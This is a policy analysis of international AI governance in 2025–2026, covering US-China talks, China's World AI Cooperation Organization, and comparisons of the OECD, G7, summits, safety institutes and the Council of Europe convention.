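The plan rests on sovereign equality and non-interference, but its reviews and rulings would let outsiders judge what a government does at home. The best answer is that a state exercises its sovereignty when it accepts a duty. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, held in 1923 that the right to make binding agreements is an attribute of sovereignty. An inspection is not interference if the government agreed to it in a treaty, and the treaty is compatible with equality if every member accepts the same procedure.

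The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that international inspections can work for China and the United States. Both have let inspectors into chemical plants, including commercial ones, under rules that apply to all members. They agreed because they wanted to check on others as well. But when Congress implemented the treaty, it allowed the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. The same exception applied to an AI treaty could cover most frontier laboratories.

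Consent solves the legal problem but not the political one, because a government can still refuse to sign, exclude the most important subjects, or leave after an unwelcome ruling. Governments with the most dangerous projects have the strongest reasons to do so. The experts' gradual approach to treaty duties gives cautious governments time to gain confidence, but also time to build AI systems that they later refuse to open to inspectors.

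### China's record on outside review

China has complied with many WTO rulings. After it lost a case about its limits on exports of rare earths, metals used in electronics and magnets, it removed the quotas in January 2015 and the export taxes a few months later. It also joined the substitute appeal procedure when the Appellate Body stopped working. But in 2025 it introduced new rare-earth controls in response to American tariffs (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Associated Press).

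China's record is much worse when it believes its territory or internal security is at stake. It ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1996, and the convention provides for compulsory arbitration with some exceptions. When the Philippines brought a case over the South China Sea in 2013, China refused to take part. The tribunal ruled in 2016 that most of the Philippines' claims fell outside the exceptions and that China's claim to historic rights over the sea's resources had no legal basis. China called the ruling null and void. The World Internet Conference experts list the convention among the successes that AI governance should learn from.

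The closest precedent for inspecting an AI laboratory is the search for the origin of COVID-19. China admitted an international team to Wuhan in early 2021. That July, the World Health Organization proposed a further study that included audits of laboratories in the area. A Chinese vice-minister rejected the plan, calling it disrespectful to common sense and arrogant towards science. Chinese officials had reason to resent the political accusations surrounding the search, but AI inspections would take place amid similar ones.

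The pattern suggests that China accepts outside review when, as in trade, it gains from the same rules and the stakes are mainly commercial. Review of a frontier AI laboratory would be closer to the cases China has refused. Chinese diplomats have not offered to depart from this pattern. According to China Daily (2026), ambassador Fu Cong again called the UN the "main channel" for AI governance at a UN briefing on 31 July 2026. He warned that too much regulation would stifle innovation and that giving companies free rein would also be dangerous. None of these statements commits China to accepting binding rulings.

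The United States has a similar record. In 1985 it walked out of a World Court case about its support for rebels in Nicaragua. It lost the next year and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. The two countries whose consent matters most have therefore both rejected rulings by tribunals whose authority they had earlier accepted in part.

### The American, European and Indian positions

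In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies. He argued that preoccupation with social equity, climate and existential risk held back progress, and that independent nations should cooperate by choice.

The administration has repeated this position since its vote against the members of the UN's Scientific Panel. On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected a "globalist scheme" to control AI (Revell, *Trump rebrands AI, rejects 'globalist scheme' to control tech*, 2026) and that his government would now call the technology "super intelligence" (AFP, *Trump rejects international regulation of AI*, 2026). Kratsios then told the Security Council that the United States was already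 taking steps to develop AI safely, saw no grounds for pausing it or limiting it through new global bodies, and wanted each country to make its own arrangements (Anadolu Ajansı, *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*, 2026).

The argument for national control has some force, because voters can remove a government that regulates badly but not a UN body. The claim that existing steps are enough is weaker. Brookings notes that an executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the federal government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, but compliance is voluntary and the order explicitly rules out compulsory licences. A government that does not require pre-release access from its own companies is unlikely to let the UN require it.

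Many American allies disagree with Washington about global oversight of AI. In September 2026 about twenty countries, including Germany and Canada, called for a global body to oversee AI, and the United States did not join them (Hallas, 2026, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*). Support for international oversight therefore extends well beyond China and its partners. A proposal from such a group might attract governments that would distrust one written mostly in Beijing.

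The EU has more experience than anyone else in enforcing common rules among sovereign states. Its AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The EU would probably welcome reviews and common standards at the UN, provided that they included human rights, as it argued in Geneva. It is much less likely to let a UN tribunal weaken its own law. It also works closely with Washington on supply chains, and in June 2026 the EU and Germany were among ten new partners in Pax Silica, an American-led group covering those for chips, AI and rare earths.

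India wants global rules but has long resisted unequal ones. At the G20 summit in November 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi proposed a global compact on AI with human oversight, safety by design, transparency and a ban on uses such as deepfakes and terrorism. The same month, his government published domestic guidelines that relied mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures. India has never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it objects to permanently dividing countries into those that may have nuclear weapons and those that may not. In 2023, it also stopped a WTO ruling on its technology tariffs from taking effect by appealing to the organization's defunct Appellate Body. India would probably support a platform that offered access to AI and applied the same duties to everyone, but it would be hard to persuade it to accept binding arbitration or the shared-future slogan,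 which Indian diplomats oppose.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed directly

The United States and China recognised some common dangers before they began to negotiate about them. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collected public statements and found that experts in both countries worried about systems that might escape human control. The search was not systematic and could not capture private views. The paper also showed an early difference over forums. China supported talks at the UN on a new institution, while an American bill sought coalitions of "like-minded countries". The American preference for smaller groups therefore predates the second Trump administration.

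The governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, without a joint result. Presidents Biden and Xi made their statement on human control of nuclear weapons in Lima that November. Since then, three meetings between Trump and Xi in 2026 have produced a more regular process:

| Date | Place | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May | Beijing | New channels for consultation |
| September | Washington | A regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents |
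| November | Shenzhen | Humans to take part in military decisions that use AI |

Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure whether the May channels would prove useful. An analysis from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai was more hopeful, arguing that the visit had given AI a more pragmatic place in strategic talks. Chinese state media and commentators saw the plan for further talks as a sign of American weakness. According to Asia Times (2026), they said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand.

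The incident channel is the most important result for safety. American officials had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that threatened national security, but the White House's account does not define an incident, as *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out. The Chinese account in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) is just as brief. It calls the technology AI throughout, while the White House said both leaders had agreed to call it super intelligence.

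On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). These details matter because a warning about a fast-moving attack helps only if someone with authority reads it that night.

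The Shenzhen agreement goes further than the nuclear statement, but how far is unclear. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Bessent as saying that humans should take part in "any military decisions" and, later in the interview, that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. An armed drone that chose and attacked a single vehicle by itself would break the first version but perhaps not the second. Neither version includes a way to check compliance.

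The United States and China continued to compete during the talks. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

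These agreements bypass the UN, as the American side intends. Stan quotes Kratsios's warning that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The main drawback for other countries is that they receive no warnings, so a US-China channel would not have helped Australia in the Medicare case.

The direct talks could still make a UN system easier to build. Participants in the Brookings meeting doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as incidents involving open models or the reporting of financial-system risks. If the two governments agree on what counts as an incident and what a warning should contain, the UN platform could use the same standards for other countries. The United States has already accepted the idea of warning a rival about dangerous AI, so it objects more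 to UN authority than to the duty to warn. A UN contact list for any country to send and receive such warnings would give the UN very little additional authority. The Shenzhen agreement also covers military AI, which the General Assembly excluded from its Panel and Dialogue.

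## The World AI Cooperation Organization and its relation to the UN

Like the United States, China has worked on AI governance outside the UN. In July 2026 China and 28 other countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. WAICO has its own treaty and members, and the General Assembly has no authority over it. Chinese diplomats still call the UN the "main channel" for AI governance, so China's decision to found a separate body needs explanation.

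### From a speech to a signed agreement

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). China's Action Plan, released the same day, no longer called for a UN institution to govern AI, which suggests that Chinese officials now hoped to establish a new institution in Shanghai rather than at the UN.

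Chinese officials at first described WAICO as a body that would write rules. Ma Zhaoxu of the foreign ministry said it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Xu (2025), a commentator for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, called the proposal "a pivotal step" in rethinking the international order for technology. A year later officials talked more about development. In June 2026 CGTN (2026) presented WAICO as a response to the Global South's call to narrow the digital divide.

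| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 July 2025 | Li Qiang proposes the organisation |
| 1 November 2025 | Xi Jinping promotes it to Asia-Pacific leaders |
| 17 June 2026 | Chinese officials say preparations are speeding up |
| 16 July 2026 | 29 countries sign the agreement in Shanghai |
| 30–31 July 2026 | Eight more countries sign |
| 6 November 2026 | China's legislature approves ratification |

Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement for China, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present. Xi announced the new body at the conference the next day.

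### Signed but not yet running

Chinese officials call every signatory a "founding member", but a government that signs a treaty usually takes on its duties only once the government has ratified it, often with parliament's approval, and the treaty has entered into force. Until then, the signature shows that the government intends to join, and the law of treaties requires the government not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

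Eight more countries signed the agreement at the end of July. Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) describes representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signing it in the presence of a Chinese official. Some accounts say these countries "acceded", but a state accedes to a treaty when it joins without having signed it.

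The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to ratify it and would keep working to get the organisation running. Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026) reports that he put the number of founding members at 38, one more than at the end of July, but did not name the new member or say when the agreement would enter into force.

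In November 2026, WAICO had 38 declared founders and its host's ratification, but China was still setting it up. An earlier Chinese project, the International Organization for Mediation in Hong Kong, opened in October 2025, after 33 countries signed its convention that May. WAICO's slower start may mean little, since most parliaments need more than a few months to approve a treaty. But not all 38 founders were yet bound by its rules.

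### What the agreement sets up

The clearest English summary of the agreement is *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese policy on technical standards. Any state may apply to join. A Council of members makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can create working groups and other subsidiary bodies, and can admit any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation as an observer.

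WAICO's stated aims repeat familiar themes of Chinese diplomacy. It is to follow the purposes and principles of the UN Charter, respect national sovereignty and the diversity of civilisations, and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". It is also meant to create a non-discriminatory environment for AI development, an aim similar to one in the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on capacity-building.

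Sun and Zhou (2026), in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, a report for Xinhua, set out the work planned for the first years:

- Capacity-building has priority, through policy exchanges, technical cooperation, training and joint research.
- WAICO will match countries that need AI systems with those that can supply them, and encourage joint open-source projects.
- It will support the UN by helping to carry out the Global Digital Compact and the UN's development goals.

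Members would apparently give up very little. Sun and Zhou say membership will not affect a country's cooperation with others or place "unnecessary" limits on its AI development. That assurance matters to Serbia, for example, which has signed the agreement but is also a candidate to join the EU, where it would have to apply the AI Act. It also means WAICO could not do most of what the World Internet Conference experts want from their UN platform, such as require safety tests or halt research in an emergency.

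Safety is not one of WAICO's three priorities, though risk appears among its aims. Its working groups could exchange safety research or translate tests into more languages. SESEC mentions no formal place for companies, researchers or civil society, though a working group could invite them.

### Votes, money and the right to leave

Sun and Zhou say the agreement also contains rules on decision-making and membership. Neither they nor SESEC says what majority a decision needs, how members will share the costs or how a member can leave. These rules will show how much say the other members have, and two development banks based in China illustrate how far such rules can differ.

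A Chinese headquarters does not settle who runs an organisation. At the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in Beijing, votes depend largely on how much capital each country provides, and China has about 26 per cent of them. The most important decisions require 75 per cent, so China can block them alone. Both of the bank's presidents so far have been Chinese. The New Development Bank in Shanghai gave equal shares to its five founders, Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, and its presidents have come from India and Brazil.

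Financial contributions will be harder to balance than votes. On the scale that the UN uses to divide its regular budget, China pays about 20 per cent and the other 36 countries that signed in July pay roughly 6 per cent between them. If WAICO used the same proportions, China would pay about 77 per cent of its budget. Equal payments would avoid this, but they would have to be small enough for Lesotho and Dominica to afford, so the whole budget would be tiny.

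A rule of one country, one vote would therefore give most of the votes to countries that paid little, while one member provided most of the money. Many UN bodies have the same imbalance, though seldom to this degree. In practice, China could decide whether to fund any programme the Council approved.

The terms for leaving WAICO matter less than they would in a safety treaty with inspections, where a country's exit would stop the other members from inspecting its laboratories. A country that left WAICO would mainly lose training and contacts.

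### Who has signed

| Region | Number | Signatories by 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, with Russia | 16 | Brunei, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam |
| Africa | 13 | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Zambia |
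| Latin America and the Caribbean | 5 | Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua, Venezuela |
| Elsewhere in Europe and the Caucasus | 3 | Belarus, Georgia, Serbia |

The 37 countries on SESEC's list make up about a fifth of the UN's members. SESEC also cites an estimate by a Chinese government-linked centre that they have nearly half of the world's land and people. That estimate is generous, since ordinary population figures put their total at about 3.3 billion people, or 40 per cent of the world's population, including 1.4 billion in China.

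China is WAICO's only supplier of frontier AI, and the other 36 signatories are customers with little advanced AI of their own. The Scientific Panel counted only 13 notable models in 2025 from countries other than the United States and China. The 36 signatories probably account for few of these, since the count also covers Europe, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Israel. Some signatories have other strengths, such as Malaysia, which has become a major site for data centres, and Brazil and Indonesia, which are very large markets.

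As expected, the United States did not sign, and neither did Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea or any EU member. The absences among developing countries are a better guide to WAICO's appeal. India was the only full member of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation not to sign. Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, which belong to BRICS with China, also did not sign. Nigeria, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Singapore are absent too, although Singapore has done as much as almost any small state to develop AI testing.

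Fewer than a quarter of the Group of 77's 134 members have signed. Many of the others may be waiting to see what WAICO offers, and some may join once it starts work. For now, WAICO can't claim to speak for the developing world, and the Group of 77 has a much better claim to do so at the UN.

The membership also creates an obstacle to joint research. Russia, Iran, Cuba and several other signatories are under American sanctions or strict export controls. An American university or chip company would need legal advice before joining a project open to all members, and many would stay away. WAICO's technical work could come to depend on Chinese equipment even if its Council preferred a mixture.

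### Why China went outside the UN

The Chinese explanation starts with the failings of existing AI governance. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary published in the Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily after the ratification vote, argues that governance lags behind the technology, is badly fragmented and gives developing countries far too little representation.

The point about representation is well founded. Most African countries had no part in the initiatives that the UN Advisory Body examined, and 13 of them have now signed the WAICO agreement. But fragmentation is a strange argument for founding another organisation, especially from a government that had warned against "reinventing the wheel" a month before the signing. Anyone who took that warning at face value would have expected China to put the money and staff into a UN programme.

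Setting up the organisation outside the UN was reasonable for a government that wanted to deliver training and equipment soon. A new treaty organisation needs the consent only of the governments that want it, and China went from proposal to signature in under twelve months. The UN took 17 months from the Advisory Body's final report to appoint the Scientific Panel, which has no budget of its own. The United States then voted against the Panel's members, and could have opposed a larger UN programme at every stage.

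WAICO also gives China advantages that it would not get by working through the UN. As host and founder, China could draft the agreement, choose the first priorities and invite ministers to Shanghai each year. It gets credit for help that might go unnoticed within a UN budget, and its companies meet foreign buyers through the matching service. These motives are compatible with a wish to help poor countries, and governments that give aid usually act from both self-interest and a wish to help.

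The more serious problem for the WIC experts' plan is that WAICO would weaken the bargain behind it, in which poorer countries accept safety rules in return for help with development. WAICO offers that help without the rules, so a health ministry that can get AI training and a working system through WAICO has less reason to accept reporting duties at the UN to get them. The effect would be small at first, because China has pledged only a modest number of training places, but it would grow with WAICO's budget.

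### Guterres in Shanghai

Secretary-General Guterres attended the WAICO signing on 16 July. In a speech the next day, he called the organisation a "natural development" of the AI initiative that Xi had proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Supporters of WAICO can point to both, since he would probably have sent a deputy, or at least avoided praising the organisation, if he had seen it as a rival.

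His next remarks are more ambiguous. He said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and that every nation needs a seat at the table. In Shanghai this sounded like support for the new organization, which includes small states such as Lesotho and Togo. But it has only 29 countries, and the UN is the only body with a place for every nation, so his remarks could also be read as support for the UN. He was also a guest of the Chinese government, whose news agency selected the quotations.

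The Secretary-General cannot commit the UN's members by attending a ceremony. On formal links, officials said in July only that WAICO would explore cooperation with the UN and other international and regional organisations, as Sun and Zhou report. The promise to help carry out the Global Digital Compact is also weaker than it looks, because the Compact is so broad that almost any AI course for foreign officials would count as implementing it.

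At the conference, Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said WAICO could become a leading international institution that shapes the future of global AI, which is hard to reconcile with a supporting role. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), summarising a report by the Chinese business magazine Caixin, describes WAICO as part of a push to shape technology governance outside the UN system.

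SESEC goes further and reads WAICO as the result of years of Chinese effort to build an alternative to existing rules. It calls WAICO a counterpart, aimed at developing countries, to the Global Partnership on AI, a group linked to the OECD. If that comparison is right, WAICO mainly competes with clubs of rich countries, and the UN is a bystander. The overlap with UN work is real all the same:

| WAICO's planned work | Who already does it |
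|---|---|
| Training and joint research | ITU, UNESCO and the UN's new network of training centres |
| Exchanges on policy | The Global Dialogue |
| Technical standards | ITU, and the standards bodies ISO and IEC outside the UN |
| Carrying out the Global Digital Compact | The UN's digital office and UN agencies |
| Matching suppliers with users | No close equivalent |

Two organisations can train officials without harming each other, because far more people need training than either could reach. Duplicate policy meetings do more damage, since a small foreign ministry may have only one person covering AI, who must then choose between meetings in Shanghai and Geneva.

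### Whose standards

Competition would matter most in standards. Xinhua's list of priorities omits them, but RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's main functions, along with making different systems work together and supporting open-source software. RCC is an association of communications authorities from former Soviet states, and six of its members signed the agreement. Its account fits what Ma said in 2025 about starting with technical and ethical guidelines.

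SESEC worries that members may adopt Chinese-led standards without ever formally choosing them, and compares WAICO with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure abroad. SESEC works for European standards interests, so it has a stake in the matter, but the process it fears is easy to imagine:

1. Through WAICO, a health ministry obtains a Chinese system that reads X-rays.
2. Its technicians learn the system's data formats and safety checks.
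3. When the ministry buys more equipment, it asks for products that fit what it already has.
4. A supplier from Brazil or Germany must adapt its product or lose the sale.

No government has coerced anyone at any of these steps, and the ministry may be better off, since a Chinese standard that works is more useful than none. American cloud companies have gained customers in much the same way. The ministry loses out later if it finds that changing supplier costs too much, or that the built-in safety checks do not suit its patients.

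Trade law could strengthen this effect. World Trade Organization members must generally base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. In 2000 they agreed on principles for bodies that write such standards, including that they should be open to all WTO members and avoid duplicating each other's work. WAICO's open membership would help it meet the first condition, but its overlap with ITU and ISO would be an argument against accepting its standards. If governments did come to accept them as international, a member could rely on them to defend its rules against an American or European trade complaint.

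WAICO could avoid most of this by writing no standards itself. It could pay for experts from countries such as Kenya and Laos to join ITU and ISO committees, where few now take part, and help their governments apply the resulting standards. That would bring more countries into rule-making without creating a separate set of rules.

### Supporter or rival

As of November 2026, WAICO looks more like a Chinese-led development agency for AI than a rival to the UN in governing AI. It has not asked for authority over states, and the UN platform it might compete with does not exist. But its support for the UN so far consists of words in an agreement and a friendly visit, while the headquarters, the agreement and the first ratification are all Chinese achievements.

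| What to watch | Would suggest support for the UN | Would suggest competition |
|---|---|---|
| Formal link | A written division of tasks with UN agencies | Only general statements of cooperation |
| Money | China pays into a UN fund for AI as well | China gives to WAICO instead |
| Secretariat | An open contest for the top post, with staff from many countries | Chinese officials in most senior posts |
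| Standards | Drafts go to ITU or ISO | WAICO projects require its own or Chinese standards |
| Conduct at the UN | Members ask for stronger UN bodies | Members ask to move UN tasks to Shanghai |

Observer status at the General Assembly would prove little about WAICO's relationship with the UN. The Assembly gave it to both China-based development banks in December 2018, and it mainly allows an organisation to attend and sometimes speak. An agreement with ITU on who trains regulators and who writes standards would be much better evidence, because WAICO would have to leave some of that work to ITU.

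A large Chinese share of WAICO's budget would not prove much, since China's economy is so much larger than the other members' that almost any fair formula would produce one. China's next contribution would be a better test. Guterres's proposed fund for AI capacity was still looking for donors in November. If China paid a substantial sum into such a fund while also funding WAICO, the claim that WAICO and the UN belong together would be credible. Contributions to WAICO alone would suggest that China cares more about the UN's endorsement of its AI policy than about strengthening the UN.

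The choice of the first head of the Secretariat may come sooner. SESEC reported in August that WAICO had not settled its leadership. A Chinese appointee would be normal for a new organisation in its host country and would not by itself show Chinese control. A second Chinese appointee, or a Chinese head with power to choose projects without the Council, would be stronger evidence of it. An experienced official from Kenya, Brazil or Indonesia would make it easier for hesitant governments such as Nigeria and Mexico to join, and harder for China to treat the organisation as its own.

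The development banks also offer some reassurance. When China launched the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, the United States urged its allies to stay out because it feared a rival to the World Bank. Britain, Germany and France joined anyway and pressed for strict lending rules, and the World Bank co-financed several of the new bank's early projects. WAICO has attracted no comparable members so far. For it to develop in the same direction, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and the other larger members will have to apply the pressure, and they will have most influence before the Council adopts its first rules and budget.

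## Comparison with other international initiatives

WAICO and the proposed UN platform would join more than a hundred institutions that help to govern AI across borders. The count comes from Johannes Geith and other researchers, as reported in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026). None of these institutions ranks above the others, many do similar work, and they are concentrated in Europe. The table compares seven of the best known with the UN platform that the World Internet Conference experts propose.

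| Initiative | Who may join | What binds | What it covers | Who checks | What it has produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN platform (proposed) | All UN members | Treaties, added gradually | Safety, access, standards, disputes | The platform, through reviews | Nothing yet |
| OECD principles, 2019 | OECD members and other willing governments | Nothing | Trustworthy AI and national policy | OECD staff report on progress | Common definitions, a policy database, an incident monitor |
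| Global Partnership on AI, 2020 | Countries that share its democratic values | Nothing | Research and policy advice | Nobody | Expert reports |
| G7 Hiroshima process, 2023 | G7 members, with outside supporters | Nothing | Developers of advanced AI | Companies report on themselves | A code of conduct and company reports |
| AI summits, 2023–2026 | Governments and companies that the host invites | Nothing | Safety at first, later also growth and access | Nobody officially | Declarations, company promises, a scientific report |
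| Network of AI safety institutes, 2024 | Invited governments | Nothing | Tests of advanced models | Members compare their methods | Joint tests |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Members, the EU and states that helped draft it, later others | A treaty, not yet in force | Human rights, democracy, the rule of law | National oversight bodies and a conference of members | 21 signatures, one ratification |
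| BRICS statement, 2025 | BRICS members | Nothing | Development, sovereignty, the UN's role | Nobody | A common position |

### Where the initiatives stood in 2026

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries separate from the EU, wrote the only treaty among the seven. The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists 21 signatories as of late October 2026, two years after the convention opened for signature, including the United States, Japan, Canada and Uruguay. Only the EU had ratified it by then, in May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so all three are still missing.

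Even in force, the convention would let governments choose how to address the risks from private companies. They would have to either apply the convention's duties to those companies or take other measures to address the risks. Norway and the EU chose to apply the duties, while Ukraine chose other measures. The EU plans to meet its obligations through its existing AI Act, so ratification changes little for companies there.

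The OECD principles are older and less demanding. Governments adopted them in 2019 and revised them in 2024, by which time they had 47 adherents, including non-members such as Brazil, Egypt and Singapore. Their most useful product may be a definition of an AI system, which the EU and the Council of Europe largely adopted in their legal texts. The Global Partnership on AI has worked within the OECD since 2024 and mainly produces studies. One of these, *Assuring AI in 2025* (Cortés, Yoshinaga and colleagues, 2025), reviews the work of the safety institutes and makes recommendations on testing generative models. The review is useful, but it also shows a small group of countries paying one body to study another.

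The G7's Hiroshima process began under Japan's presidency in 2023 and led to a voluntary code of conduct for developers. Since 2025, companies have published answers to a standard set of questions about how they manage risk. Officials updated the questions in May 2026, but the texts that G7 leaders adopted at Évian in June did not mention the process, according to Brookings. The leaders focused more on protecting children online, and invited the heads of several AI companies to lunch. Their main statement on AI in 2025 did not use the word "safety", as Kraus (2025) pointed out in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*.

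The AI summits moved in a similar direction, with about three times as many governments taking part by 2026 as at the start, while safety took up a smaller part of the agenda. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration about the risks of frontier AI. In Seoul six months later, 16 developers promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and publish plans for severe risks, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such plans, but Meta published its first in February 2025, just before the deadline. The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit that month. In New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries, again including the United States and China, endorsed a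 declaration without concrete commitments.

The network of AI safety institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were the United States, Britain, the EU, France, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. They have run joint tests, including some of AI agents. In December 2025 they replaced "safety" in the network's name with "measurement, evaluation and science". The new name describes the work fairly well, but it also suits the American government, which dislikes talk of AI safety.

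In July 2025, BRICS leaders issued a statement on AI in Rio de Janeiro that called for a central UN role in global AI governance, respect for national sovereignty and wider access for developing countries. The statement created no organisation, but it matters politically because India endorsed it. India has since stayed out of WAICO and opposes China's shared-future slogan, so support for a central UN role is wider than support for China's own institutions.

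### How far the UN proposal goes beyond them

These initiatives differ most from the World Internet Conference experts' plan in verification. None of the seven gives outsiders a right to enter a laboratory or see a developer's test results. The safety institutes come closest, but they test models by agreement with the companies. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, made such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, as Brookings notes.

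The G7 and the founders of the safety network are mostly allies who share intelligence and trade freely, but even they have not agreed to inspect each other's developers. A group of 193 governments, many of them rivals, is less likely to do so, which weakens the prospects for the proposed oversight powers. Binding rules of any kind are also rare. *Governance Gaps* (2025), a study by the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, covers 734 AI policy instruments from 78 countries and regional organisations. Only 24 of them, about 3 per cent, are laws or binding agreements.

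The initiatives also differ in what they offer poorer countries. A regulator in Ghana can use the OECD's definitions and the institutes' published test methods for free, but neither the OECD nor the institutes promise computers, staff or money. The BRICS statement supports such help but doesn't fund it. The WIC experts' plan is the only initiative in the table that combines safety duties with development finance, though this means a dispute over money could delay the safety rules.

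### Counting who takes part

The WIC experts cite two counts of participation to support their case for a universal body. The better-known count comes from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, which checked how many of seven initiatives each UN member had joined by 2024.

| Initiatives joined | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 7 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 23 | 21 | 118 |

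The seven initiatives were the OECD principles, the G20 principles, the group that drafted the Council of Europe convention, a 2022 declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, the Bletchley Declaration and the statement by ministers in Seoul. The G20 took its principles from the OECD's, and Seoul was the next summit after Bletchley, so a country close to one of these processes could easily be counted twice.

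The number of countries that had joined every initiative depends on which initiatives are counted. Without the G7 statement, which only G7 members could join, that number would rise to nine, because it would include the two countries that had joined the other six. The number that had joined none would still be 118, since every G7 member had also joined the other six.

That figure depends much more on what the Advisory Body left out. It excluded UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, and regional agreements such as the African Union's AI strategy. All UN members could take part in the resolutions, which the Assembly adopted without a vote, so including either resolution would reduce the 118 to zero. The exclusions were reasonable for measuring participation in initiatives outside the UN that span several regions, and the Advisory Body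 stated them openly. But the World Internet Conference experts call its sample "the seven major AI governance initiatives" of recent years without mentioning that it leaves out the UN's own work.

The count is also out of date. Only six African countries had joined any of the seven initiatives, but 13 signed the WAICO agreement in July 2026, so including WAICO would add at least seven more countries from Africa alone. WAICO gives countries such as Tanzania and Laos more representation in AI institutions generally, but it does not give them a place in the meetings where American, European and Japanese officials compare safety tests.

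The experts' other figure, six countries out of 40, comes from Zeng Yi's *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025). The six are the United States, Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The experts write that these countries "signed" five safety declarations and initiatives, but one of the five was attendance at the first meeting of the safety network, and two were texts about military AI.

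| What counts as taking part | Countries out of 40 |
|---|---|
| All five activities | 6 |
| The four texts, without the meeting | 8 |
| The Bletchley and Seoul texts only | 20 |

Half of the countries in the index had therefore signed both texts mainly about civilian AI safety. A missing signature does not always mean that a country was excluded. China sent officials to the 2024 summit on military AI but did not endorse its main text. The index records no participation by Denmark, Sweden and five other EU countries, although the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration. South Africa is the only African country among the 40, so the figure of 6 is almost useless as evidence about the poorest countries.

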